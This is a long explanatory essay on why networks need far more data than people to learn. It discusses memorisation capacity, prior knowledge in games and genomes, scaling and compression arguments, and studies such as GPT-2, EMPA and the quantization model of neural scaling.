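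In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained networks on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. They measured how much more compactly a trained network could encode the strings, and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter in networks with fewer than 7 million parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in another experiment with random data, so the figure depends on the network, the task and the training.

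Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a comparable estimate for people. For each part of language, they estimated how uncertain a learner would be at the start and subtracted the uncertainty that remains in an adult:

| Part of language | Best guess, in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sound sequences of 40,000 words and idioms | 400,000 |
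| Meanings of those words and idioms | 12,000,000 |
| How common each word is | 80,000 |
| Grammar | 697 |

Mollica and Piantadosi estimate the total at about 12.5 million bits, or nearly 2,000 bits for every day of an 18-year childhood. Almost all of it depends on the assumption that a word's meaning is a position in a 300-dimensional space and that each dimension takes one bit to specify. With other assumptions, the total ranges from 0.8 million to 40.8 million bits. They also leave out several kinds of knowledge, including which words tend to follow one another, which is what a language model learns to predict.

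The grammar figure is surprisingly small, and probably too low. It comes from 111 textbook sentences and counts only the information needed to group the words of each sentence correctly. A three-word sentence has two possible groupings, so picking the right one takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796, so it takes about 14 bits. Grouping alone does not determine who "herself" refers to, which is one of the rules on which small networks did worse than children. Yet even if the true figure were 100 times higher, grammar would take up a tiny part of a network's storage. Small networks have trouble with such rules because they fail to learn them from the text, not because they lack the storage.

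Dividing storage by experience gives the number of bits kept per word. For the network, Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text, or about 11 trillion words:

person: 12.5 million bits ÷ 200 million words ≈ 0.06 bits per word

network: 8 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 11 trillion words ≈ 0.0026 bits per word

By this measure, a person keeps about 24 times as much information from each word as a network does, or 44 times as much if the network stores only 2 bits per parameter. The uncertainty in Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate alone means the ratio could be anywhere from under 2 to more than 140.

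The ratio is very weak evidence about whether people or networks learn better. The human figure covers knowledge of the language and omits everything people learn through it, such as history or news about neighbours. The network's figure is an upper limit on everything it could store, extrapolated from networks a thousand times smaller. Most importantly, the ratio depends on the size of network the developer chose to build. Meta trained a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters on about as much text as the smaller version. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the larger model could store about 0.13 bits per word, twice the human figure, although both models learned by the same method.

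At four bits a token, 15 trillion tokens hold about 2,000 times as much information as the 8-billion-parameter model can store. Morris and colleagues found that networks memorise their training text until they run out of capacity, after which they memorise less of it and rely more on general patterns. Brains may instead have capacity to spare. Zheng and Meister calculate that a brain's synapses could hold up to 5 × 10¹⁴ bits, while someone who took in 10 bits a second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire only 3 × 10¹⁰. If their estimate of intake is roughly right, a person has room to keep the details of a single event, whereas the network has to discard nearly all the details of its training text.

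## Do people learn fast because they start with more knowledge?

Someone who opens a new video game already knows what a ladder is for, but a network with random parameters does not. Prior knowledge is everything a learner brings to a task before seeing the first example, whether inherited or learned earlier. If prior knowledge explains why people learn so fast, the brain may not have a better way of learning, and networks could catch up by starting with more of it.

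### Why prior knowledge saves examples

Bayes' rule describes how an ideal learner uses evidence. The learner gives every possible rule a starting probability, called its prior, and updates it after each observation:

new probability of a rule ∝ old probability × probability of the observation if the rule is true

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and the learner rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 1,000 rules are equally likely at the start. An observation that contradicts half of the remaining rules carries one bit, so about ten such observations leave a single rule. A learner who already knows that only four rules are possible needs only two such observations.

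The saving can be far larger. Suppose a panel has four lights, and a hidden rule assigns yes or no to each pattern of lights. There are 16 patterns, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules. A learner who thinks all of these equally likely has to see every pattern, because after 15 of them two rules still fit, one giving yes for the last pattern and the other giving no. But if the learner knows that the answer is yes exactly when one particular light is on, and only has to find out which light, there are four possible rules, and two well-chosen patterns are enough. With 30 lights, the first learner needs more than a billion patterns and the second needs five.

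Every learner that generalises must therefore expect some rules more than others. Engineers call the expectations built into a network's design its inductive bias. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, an essay by a pseudonymous computer scientist, argues that inductive bias and learned knowledge are the same thing from different sources. If a network's random starting parameters happened to match those of a trained network, it would have the same knowledge without having learned anything.

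The essay also points out that evidence can contain an answer that no learner has time to work out. The number of bits is therefore the minimum evidence needed, and a network that changes its parameters in small steps may need far more than an ideal learner with the same prior knowledge.

### A game with the clues removed

*Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) measured how much people depend on prior knowledge. The researchers built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, fetches a key and opens a door. They didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game in several versions that hid different clues but kept the same rules and shortest route. A new group of 120 people played each version.

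| What the player saw | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for the monster | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space that looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
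| All these clues hidden together | more than 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. But knowing what a key is for mattered less than two more general expectations, that distinct objects are worth investigating and that things that look alike behave alike. Changing gravity or the arrow keys had smaller effects, raising the time to about three minutes.

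People wandered almost at random when all the visual clues were hidden. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many players said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average may understate the difficulty because many people quit and play stopped at 30 minutes.

The full game was too hard for the learning programs of the time, so Dubey and colleagues compared people with a network on a smaller game. People finished it in about 3,000 actions, or about 6,500 when the pictures no longer showed what objects were or where a player could stand. The network, which received an extra reward for curiosity, took about 4 million actions in both cases, counting only the runs in which it succeeded. It therefore took about 1,300 times as many actions as people when the pictures included those clues, and about 600 times as many when they didn't.

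Making similar objects look different was the only visual change that slowed the network, which then needed nearly twice as many actions. The network was convolutional, so it applied the same pattern detectors to every part of an image, and its design already included the assumption that things that look alike are alike.

Nobody tested people on the small game with every clue hidden. If they slowed down 11-fold, as they did in the large game, they would need about 33,000 actions. The network would need between 4 and 8 million, depending on how much the loss of similarity slowed it. That is 120 to 240 times as many actions as people would need, so visual knowledge would explain a factor of roughly 5 to 11 in the original ratio of 1,300. Prior knowledge as a whole must explain more, because these players still knew that objects fall, that arrow keys move a character and that games have goals.

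The same expectations can mislead people. In another small game, 30 people walked a robot straight to a princess, assuming she was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward. A learner who gives the true rule a prior probability of one in a million needs about 20 bits of evidence to find it, even if that learner picks up familiar games quickly.

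### Giving the knowledge to a program

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program, EMPA, some of the knowledge people start with and compared it with 300 people on 90 simple video games. Every object appeared as a plain block whose colour varied from player to player, so people could not guess what an object did from how it looked. They still usually finished a game within 1,000 actions.

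EMPA starts with the notions that the world contains objects, that some of them move or chase others, and that contact between two objects has a regular effect, such as pushing or destroying. It then repeats a cycle:

1. It finds the set of game rules that best explains what has happened so far.
2. It looks for kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch, and makes bringing them together a goal.
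3. It uses its current rules to simulate possible actions and picks a promising plan, either to learn more or to win.

Even with only ten kinds of objects, EMPA has more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible sets of rules to choose from, and it treats them all as equally likely. But identifying the right set takes only about 125 bits of information (log₂ of 3.6 × 10³⁷), which an efficient learner could collect in a few hundred actions. EMPA's advantage comes from excluding other rules from the start, such as one under which the same collision has a different effect every time.

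The researchers measured efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels a player completed by the number completed per action. EMPA's score was between a tenth and ten times the human score on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep-learning program, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game, people and EMPA finished all the levels within 500 actions, while DDQN took 100,000 actions to finish four levels and had not finished the fifth after a million.

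One reader of an essay by Knoche cited EMPA as evidence that prior knowledge explains the gap, and another objected that EMPA isn't a deep-learning system. That objection is fair if EMPA is used as evidence about what neural networks can do. But EMPA shows that a learner with the right starting knowledge can match human speed on these games without any undiscovered method of learning.

But EMPA also had help beyond prior knowledge in this comparison. It received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and it described possible games in the same language the researchers had used to write them. Tsividis and colleagues accept that it might do much worse where the world doesn't fit that language so closely. Prior knowledge was also not enough by itself, since EMPA failed on many games when they replaced its purposeful exploration with random actions or weakened its planning.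 People's advantage may likewise depend on how they use what they know.

### Could evolution have done the pretraining?

Some of the knowledge people bring to a game might be inherited. If evolution trained the brain over hundreds of millions of years, a baby would start life more like a pretrained network than a randomly initialized one.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel objects that the human genome is too small. Patel puts its size at 3 gigabytes, but that overstates it. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four kinds, so it carries two bits:

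3 billion × 2 = 6 billion bits = 0.75 gigabytes

The parameters of a leading language model take up terabytes, more than a thousand times as much. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, makes the same comparison with the brain itself. Picking out one of its 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, so a list of where each of 10¹⁴ connections goes would take:

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, not counting the information needed to record the strength of each connection. Evolution therefore cannot have passed on a trained brain the way engineers copy a trained network.

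This doesn't rule out a great deal of inherited knowledge. Mollica and Piantadosi estimated that everything an adult knows about a language amounts to 12.5 million bits, about 0.2% of the genome's capacity. Even the 1 to 2% of the genome that codes for proteins could hold 60 to 120 million bits. Much of the genome has other functions, and it has to act through the growth of cells, so these figures are limits on storage, not estimates of what babies know. But if a few bits can eliminate most of the possible rules for a task, a small genome could still make learning much faster.

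#### Rules for wiring a brain

Zador argues that the genome stores rules for connecting neurons. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is short, yet it can specify a grid of any size. Such rules can produce elaborate behaviour. For example, deer mice of one species that are raised by mothers of another still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. Inherited wiring can also prepare an animal to learn. A young rat forms a mental map the first time it explores outside the nest, so its tendency to make maps is innate, though it learns the content of each map from experience.

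On this view, training an artificial network has to do the work of both evolution and learning within a lifetime, so comparing its training with a child's few years of experience is unfair. Evolution drew on the lives of an enormous number of animals. But the genome can pass on very little of that experience, a limit Zador calls the "genomic bottleneck".

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues tested the idea on a network of about 600,000 parameters that recognises handwritten digits. They trained a smaller network, of about 2,000 parameters, to generate the larger one's connections. The small network received labels for two artificial neurons and output the strength of the connection between them. The labels play roughly the role of the surface molecules that guide the wiring of real cells. With the generated connections, the large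 network recognised 94% of digits correctly before any training of its own. It scored 10% with random parameters and about 98% after ordinary training.

So a short description can encode a skill, but in this case it did not speed up the learning of a new one. A network that started with the connections inherited for recognising digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than one that started with random connections. The researchers report that the method did help networks learn new tasks when the original problem was more complex. The compression was also only 322-fold, while a human genome would need roughly 600,000-fold compression.

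#### Built-in rewards

Evolution might instead have shaped what the brain tries to learn. In *AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Patel he suspects that AI researchers have neglected this possibility. A language model has one simple loss, whereas the brain may have many built-in losses and rewards that switch on at different ages and guide a child through a curriculum. A reward can be written in a single line of computer code, so thousands of them would fit easily into a genome.

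Marblestone, drawing on a theory by Byrnes, gives the example of a fear of spiders. An older part of the brain makes a person flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards the body. Another part learns to predict the flinch, using everything else the person knows. Eventually the word "spider" is enough to set off the reaction, although the genome contains nothing about words. In this way a few crude reflexes could attach rewards to ideas that no ancestor had.

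The biological evidence is indirect. Surveys of brain cells, especially in mice, have found many more specialised types in the older regions than in the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that does much of the learning. Marblestone thinks this is what we would expect if evolution had built specific reactions into the older regions and a general learning system into the cortex. But he acknowledges that nobody knows what most of these cells do or how they connect.

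Built-in rewards might also help with the shortage of feedback. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that a teenage driver can sense how badly a lesson is going without waiting for a teacher's mark. Sutskever suspects that emotions inherited from other mammals contribute to this sense. Researchers have had some success copying one innate drive, curiosity. Knoche cites Agent57, which used rewards for novelty to beat a standard human score on all 57 games of an Atari test, including games in which ordinary rewards are rare. This shows that curiosity can help a network master difficult games, but not that the network can learn them as quickly as a person. Byrnes, whose theory inspired Marblestone, doubts that rewards explain much of the gap.

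### Could childhood have done the pretraining?

People also learn a great deal after birth. By the first driving lesson, a teenager can already judge distances, recognise pedestrians and guess what they will do next, so Knoche counts childhood as pretraining.

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare a person's 30 hours of driving lessons with all of a driverless-car company's data, but thinks that a fair comparison would still favour the brain. Byrnes says that no known learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving practice with little instruction. If one could, the companies would surely have used it, since that would have been much easier than what they did.

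In reply, Knoche gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, a program that learns Atari games from about two hours of play, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. This version would need more than 1,000 times as much memory as the computer in a Tesla. Knoche therefore thinks that the companies may have avoided this approach because the network would not fit in a car, and that training it would not have been easier. Byrnes rejects explanations based on size or cost.

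Two years of non-stop driving is about 17,500 hours, less than a fifth of the waking hours in a 16-year childhood. If Knoche's guess is right, a network could learn to drive from less total experience than a person has. But 17,500 hours is nearly 600 times the teenager's 30 hours of driving, so Knoche's proposal doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge, which is to turn general experience into driving skill with very little practice. Knoche concedes that researchers still lack a few of the ideas needed for that, particularly about how to train a world model (a learned simulator of what each action would cause) whose knowledge carries over to new tasks.

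Byrnes's argument also has a weakness. A company that has to fit its software into a car has little reason to try the experiment, so the fact that none has succeeded this way is weak evidence that it can't be done. In-context learning already shows that earlier learning can speed up later learning in networks, as it does in people, but it is still unknown whether it can speed it up as much.

### How much of the gap remains

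The size of the reduction depends heavily on the task:

| Task | Network's practice as a multiple of a person's | After allowing for prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Small platform game | About 1,300 | Roughly 120 to 240, allowing only for visual knowledge |
| 90 simple video games | Efficiency gap of over 100 on 67 games | Within 10 on 79 games, for a program with built-in knowledge and planning |
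| Driving | About 220,000 for Waymo and 11 million for Tesla | About 70 and 3,600, counting 16 years of childhood |
| Turning a statement into a question | Over 100, very roughly | No measured reduction |

The driving figures fall the most, but they are the least certain, because they count every waking hour of childhood as equal to an hour of driving. For grammar, Yang, Bisazza and their colleagues gave networks head starts, but these did not reliably help with the rules they tested. Children may still inherit some other kind of help with language, such as brain areas whose wiring suits it. For StarCraft and robot arms, nobody has separated the effect of prior knowledge from that of a better learning method.

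Sutskever suggests that evolution probably helps people more with skills that have mattered to their ancestors for longer. Animals have needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit a great deal that helps with driving or handling objects. Mathematics and programming are far too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them in this way. Since people also learn these quickly, Sutskever concludes that the brain probably has a better way of learning than neural networks do.

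The argument is suggestive, but people can draw on old abilities when they learn a new subject. A student of geometry may use inherited ways of thinking about space, and a programmer draws on years of language and schooling. Prior knowledge is a weaker explanation for the gap in Patel's comparison of a pretrained model with an educated adult. The model has read far more than the adult, but still seems to need much more teaching to learn one more skill.

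## Can learning one prediction task teach many abilities?

The term "single-task" describes what engineers train a network to predict, but one kind of prediction can call for one skill or for thousands. A network that predicts Go moves only ever has to judge positions on a Go board. A network that predicts text has to continue whatever people have written, and different passages call for different abilities:

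| Text so far | What comes next | What a good prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| "2534 + 7261 =" | 9795 | Arithmetic |
| "Janelle ate some ice cream, because" | she | Knowing that Janelle is usually a woman's name, and keeping track of who the sentence is about |
| "I hate the word 'perfume'. It's somewhat better in French:" | parfum | Some French |

The loss formula is the same in every row, but each row rewards a different ability, so text prediction can be counted as either one task or many. Scott Alexander makes a similar point about people in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In one sense a brain also predicts its next sensory input, and nobody thinks this limits people to a single skill.

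### GPT-2 and the tasks hidden in web pages

OpenAI tested this idea with GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) suspected that AI systems were narrow largely because engineers trained each one on a single task with one kind of data. Other researchers had already trained networks on as many as 17 language tasks at once, but making datasets for hundreds or thousands of tasks by hand would have been very hard. Radford and colleagues instead looked for tasks that ordinary text already contains.

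A translation program estimates p(output | input), the probability of each possible French sentence given an English one. A general system's output must also depend on the task, so the system should estimate p(output | input, task). The task, input and output can all be written as text. For example, a text can contain an instruction to translate, an English sentence and its French version, and a model that predicts this text has to translate when it reaches the French. A perfect predictor of all text would therefore predict every translation in it as well as possible. But Radford and colleagues knew that a real network might fall far short, since networks in early experiments learned tasks this way much more slowly than from direct teaching.

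They trained GPT-2 on text from 8 million web pages, then tested it on several tasks without any further training:

| Task | GPT-2's score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a passage | 55 out of 100 | People score 89 |
| Translating French into English | 11.5 out of 100 | 33.5 for the best program that had also learned without translated examples |
| Answering trivia questions | 4.1% | Under 1% for the smallest version of the model |
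| Summarising news articles | 21.4 out of 100 | 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article |

Most of these scores are poor, although the trivia was hard for people too. Alec Radford, who had thought he was good at it, got 14 out of 100 questions right. On the questions about a passage, GPT-2 did at least as well as three of four programs that had trained on more than 127,000 examples of the task. The translation result surprised the researchers most, because they had removed non-English pages from the training text. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, in sentences like the one about perfume. Comparable translation programs used roughly 500 times as much.

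The larger versions of GPT-2 also did better than the smaller ones on most of the tests. A year later, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had 117 times as many parameters and could do in-context learning.

### Prediction as compression

Information theory offers a reason to expect abilities from better prediction. Training a language model to predict text is the same as training it to compress text, as Greene (2026) explains in *Compression and Intelligence*. A good predictor can compress text by giving likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. A word with probability p under the model takes −log₂ p bits, so a word with a probability of one half takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. The total is the length of the compressed file, and the average per token is the loss that pretraining reduces.

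Greene compared two standard compression programs, gzip and zstd, with three sizes of Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The news articles and the papal encyclical in the test appeared about a year after the models, so the models could not have memorised them. Each figure is the number of bits needed per byte of text, and in English a byte is roughly one character:

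| Compressor | News from 2026 | Papal encyclical | *Finnegans Wake* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 3.03 | 2.74 | 3.68 |
| zstd | 2.47 | 2.38 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.71 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.66 | 0.61 | 1.96 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.87 |

Good compression favours general rules over memorised cases. For example, storing the sums of all 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers at about 14 bits each would take 1.1 billion bits, or more than 500 million parameters at two bits per parameter, while the method of adding and carrying can be written in a few lines. Most pairs never appear in the training text, so a network that only memorised sums would fail on new pairs. Branwen argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a small network trained briefly will memorise, because that is the quickest way to start lowering the loss. With enough examples, the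 simplest way to predict sums is to do arithmetic.

The figures in the table exclude the size of the model. The smallest Qwen3 model takes up 600 megabytes, so sending it along with one megabyte of news would far outweigh any savings from compression. Greene estimates that, with its size included, it would beat zstd only on collections larger than about 2.9 gigabytes. The sender and receiver can avoid transmitting the parameters by starting with identical untrained networks and training them on each passage as soon as it has arrived. The length of the whole message is then the sum of the losses throughout training. A network that learns slowly predicts badly for longer, which lengthens its message, so this measure of compression reflects sample efficiency as well as final skill.

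### The scaling argument

Branwen describes what a network might learn as its loss falls:

| Loss, in bits per character | What the network has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing yet |
| About 5 | How common each letter is, and how often spaces occur |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling and punctuation |
| Under 3 | Which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington" |
| About 2 | How to write sentences that begin to make sense |
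| 1 to 2 | How to sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | How to predict text as well as a person, by Branwen's estimate |

Early lessons lower the loss a great deal because they apply to every word, while later ones barely change it. A network that guesses between "he" and "she" in the sentence about Janelle wastes one bit. The full sentence in Branwen's essay has 73 characters, so learning the right pronoun saves 1/73, or about 0.014 bits per character, and far less when averaged over text with no such pronouns. Remembering that a character died ten sentences ago saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character. Branwen concludes that the last bits a network learns to save depend most on what people call intelligence.

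The scaling argument then runs as follows:

1. Each new ability lowers the loss on some passages.
2. Once a network has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can lower the loss further only by learning harder things.
3. The loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, text and computing power.

Therefore larger networks will accumulate abilities, until they have most of the abilities that people used in writing the text.

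Branwen's main evidence was the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3, during which the loss per token supposedly halved, from 3.3 to 1.73. But Branwen calculated GPT-2's loss in bits, while the formula for GPT-3 gives nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. GPT-3's loss was therefore about 2.5 bits, so the loss fell by only about a quarter. This means that a modest fall in loss can accompany a large gain in ability, but also that the size of the fall is a poor guide to what a network will be able to do.

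### Why rare skills need so much text

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a more exact account of how abilities accumulate. They suppose that a network's knowledge comes in separate pieces, such as a fact or a method for continuing a numbered list, and that the network either has a piece or lacks it. Some pieces are useful far more often than others. If we rank them from most to least used, the share of tokens that the k-th piece helps to predict is:

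share ∝ 1 / k^(α + 1)

Here α is a positive constant that depends on the data. Suppose also that a network needs a fixed number of relevant examples to learn any piece. The amount of text it needs is then:

text needed = examples needed ÷ share of tokens that use the skill

If a skill takes 1,000 examples to learn and comes up once in a million tokens, the network needs a billion tokens of general text. If it comes up once in a billion tokens, the network needs a trillion. A student can instead open a textbook that uses the skill on every page. If this model is roughly right, part of a network's apparent slowness comes from how rarely its training text demonstrates each skill, rather than from how little it learns from each demonstration. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because networks also needed far more practice than people in games where every example was relevant.

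The model also explains why the loss falls so slowly. Once a network has learned n pieces, the loss that further learning could still remove is proportional to n^(−α). Michaud and colleagues measured α at about 0.083 in Pythia, a family of language models trained on about 300 billion tokens:

text needed for twice as many skills: 2^1.083 ≈ 2.1 times as much

removable loss that remains: 2^(−0.083) ≈ 94%

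Doubling the number of skills therefore takes about twice as much text but lowers the reducible loss by only 6%. Abilities could grow steadily even while the loss curve is nearly flat.

To check that the mechanism can work, Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial puzzles. In each puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 random bits was odd or even. Some puzzles came up far more often than others. The networks learned each puzzle quite suddenly, generally starting with the common ones, but the average loss over all the puzzles fell smoothly.

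The evidence from language models is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, and grouped those that would have changed its parameters in similar ways. Many groups matched a recognisable skill, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with a slope of −1.24, where the theory predicts −1.08, but the method has an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The loss on most tokens also fell gradually as the models grew. Either most tokens depend on several skills, or the theory is wrong to assume that learning comes in separate pieces, which the researchers call their riskiest assumption.

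Later research supports parts of this account. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the same pattern of common and rare subtasks from a mathematical model of how data clusters. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by type of example and found breakthroughs that the average loss had hidden. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) offers a rival model in which each skill starts being learned when the one before it is finished. Learning twice as many skills would then take twice as much training. That is close to the factor of 2.1 calculated above, so it would be hard to distinguish the two models with ordinary measurements.

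### Does a lower loss bring the abilities that matter?

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, AI safety researcher Joar Skalse collected objections to the scaling argument, without endorsing them all. One is that a model can predict text as well as a person without matching human ability at tasks that are forms of text prediction, such as answering questions. GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all predicted words better than people do, but none of them could answer questions at a human level.

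In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than GPT-2-large, which has under a billion parameters. People did worse both in an experiment that counted how often the best guess was right and in one that measured how much probability was given to the right token. Oh and Linzen (2026) agree that current models predict upcoming words much better than human readers, and argue that this has made the models less useful for explaining how people read.

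Greene's compression figures support the same conclusion. Branwen suggested in 2020 that a model with a loss below 0.7 bits per character could replace people in any job that consists of writing. The Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.66 on fresh news, but it plainly can't do that. The comparison is loose, because estimates of human performance range from about 0.6 to 1.3 bits and come from different texts, but an average loss at the human level is clearly not enough to replace people in these jobs.

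This is possible because the average combines words the model predicts better than a person with words it predicts worse. A language model has learned the stock phrases of many professions and the names in many news stories, so it does better on a great many ordinary words. It can do worse on the few words that require careful reasoning, and these hardly affect the average. Supporters of scaling can reply that their argument requires a loss so low that the model must also get the difficult words right, not merely a loss that matches a person's average.

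Skalse answers that almost any method would succeed eventually. Given impossible amounts of text, even a lookup table like Chollet's would approach perfect prediction. A method can improve steadily with more resources and still never reach the goal in practice. The scaling argument therefore has to show that networks can learn the important abilities with a practical amount of resources.

The blogger nostalgebraist pressed this point in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), while accepting most of the argument, including that loss would keep falling and that a perfect predictor of text would have a large share of all human abilities. But the abilities that matter might lie in the last sliver of loss, a difference too small to detect without a far larger test set. Making models ten times larger would then achieve little, even if the theory was correct. On many tests, GPT-3 had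 also scored only about as well as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that engineers had trained further on each test's own examples. The blogger concluded from this that larger models would be useful but no "smarter" than GPT-3, though he no longer endorsed every claim in the essay by the time it appeared.

In the model proposed by Michaud and colleagues, doubling the number of skills a network has learned lowers its loss very little. This suggests that nostalgebraist was right to think that many abilities lie in small reductions in loss. But the model also suggests that such a doubling may be feasible, since it would take about twice the text. Nostalgebraist's forecast has failed. GPT-5.4 does well on grammar rules that GPT-2 often got wrong, and the best models now do much expert work.

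The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus collected questions about everyday situations that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong, and argued that predicting words could never give a system a model of the world. Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the larger model made fewer mistakes than the smaller one, and that a small network's failures can't show what a large one will be unable to do. He asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions, and the child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Nobody would conclude from the child's mistakes that the child lacked an essential part of the brain. Even so, Alexander thought there was only about a 50% chance that scale alone would produce a model of the world.

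Minimizing loss also teaches a network unwanted abilities. According to *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence*, a network trained on all recorded chess games would learn to play like a weak amateur as well as like a grandmaster, since the records contain both. The essay compares the several gigabytes of records with the chess program Stockfish, which takes up 3 or 4 megabytes, and concludes that most of what such a network learns is useless for winning. This overstates the waste, because a network doesn't store every game, and much of what it needs to predict a weak player, such as the rules and the common openings, also helps it predict a strong one. But a pure predictor does continue a text as the likely author would, which may be far from the best it could do. Reinforcement learning can correct this by rewarding good moves instead of likely ones.

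### Can a transformer do every kind of thinking?

A network might also fail because its design can't carry out some kinds of thought efficiently. Byrnes raised this possibility with very low confidence in *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020). In 2023 he added a note warning readers not to assume he still agreed with it.

Byrnes suggested that people understand things by searching for an explanation that fits, and can keep searching for as long as they need. Someone looking at a photograph of a camouflaged animal may see nothing for a minute and then spot it. GPT-3 has 96 layers, so each prediction always gets 96 rounds of calculation, however hard the problem is. Byrnes also doubted that a network would learn to search efficiently on its own. Engineers at DeepMind wrote the program that AlphaZero uses to search through chess moves. A network that had to imitate such a program with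 its own arithmetic might be a million times less efficient.

Developers have largely removed the limit on thinking time by letting models write out their reasoning and read it back. Each new token gets another pass through all the layers, so a 96-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning can do 960,000 rounds of calculation in sequence. It can also detect that one approach has failed and try another.

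Byrnes also doubted that a single explanation in the training text could change GPT-3's parameters enough to give it a lasting grasp of a new idea. He accepted that GPT-3 could work with a new idea while the explanation was in its input, but a physics student can read one good explanation of an unfamiliar idea, such as quantum capacitance, and use it from then on. This doubt is harder to answer than his other one, because writing out more reasoning does not change the parameters.

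### Are predictors limited to what the writers could do?

People often assume that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued against this in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Imagine a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors:

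8051, 83, 97

The writer only had to choose 83 and 97 and multiply them. A model that reads from left to right gets 8051 first and must factor it to predict what follows. If the primes had hundreds of digits, the list would still be easy to write, but no known method would let an ordinary computer predict the factors in a practical amount of time.

Yudkowsky also gives more ordinary examples. A scientist writing a paper records what happened in an experiment, while a model has to predict the result. A person can make a mistake without knowing the right answer, but to predict the mistake, a model has to know both the right answer and how that person tends to go wrong. So a model can keep lowering its loss by improving well beyond the human level.

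Training won't necessarily produce the improvement. A model trained on records of coin tosses is rewarded for predicting them, but no model will ever be able to. Yudkowsky admits that GPT won't learn to factor large numbers from lists of numbers and their factors. Readers also objected to his claim that GPT's task is harder than being a human, since people face many problems they can't solve perfectly either. His argument shows that text prediction doesn't limit a network to human-level ability, but how far a network gets depends on its design, data and computing power.

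### Can a network learn a narrow skill on its own?

Developers could save money by training a separate network for each job if a network's broad abilities were only a by-product of training it on everything. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, looked for cases in which such separate training fails. They built a hard puzzle out of four easy ones. In each easy puzzle, the network had to determine whether the number of ones at four particular positions in a string of 64 random binary digits was odd or even. In the hard puzzle, it had to do the same for all 16 positions together. A network that has solved the easy puzzles only has to combine its four answers to solve the hard one.

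The researchers trained 40 networks on the hard puzzle alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. They trained another 40 on a mixture of all five puzzles, and 27 of these learned the hard one, usually within 200 million examples, even though it made up only a fifth of the mixture.

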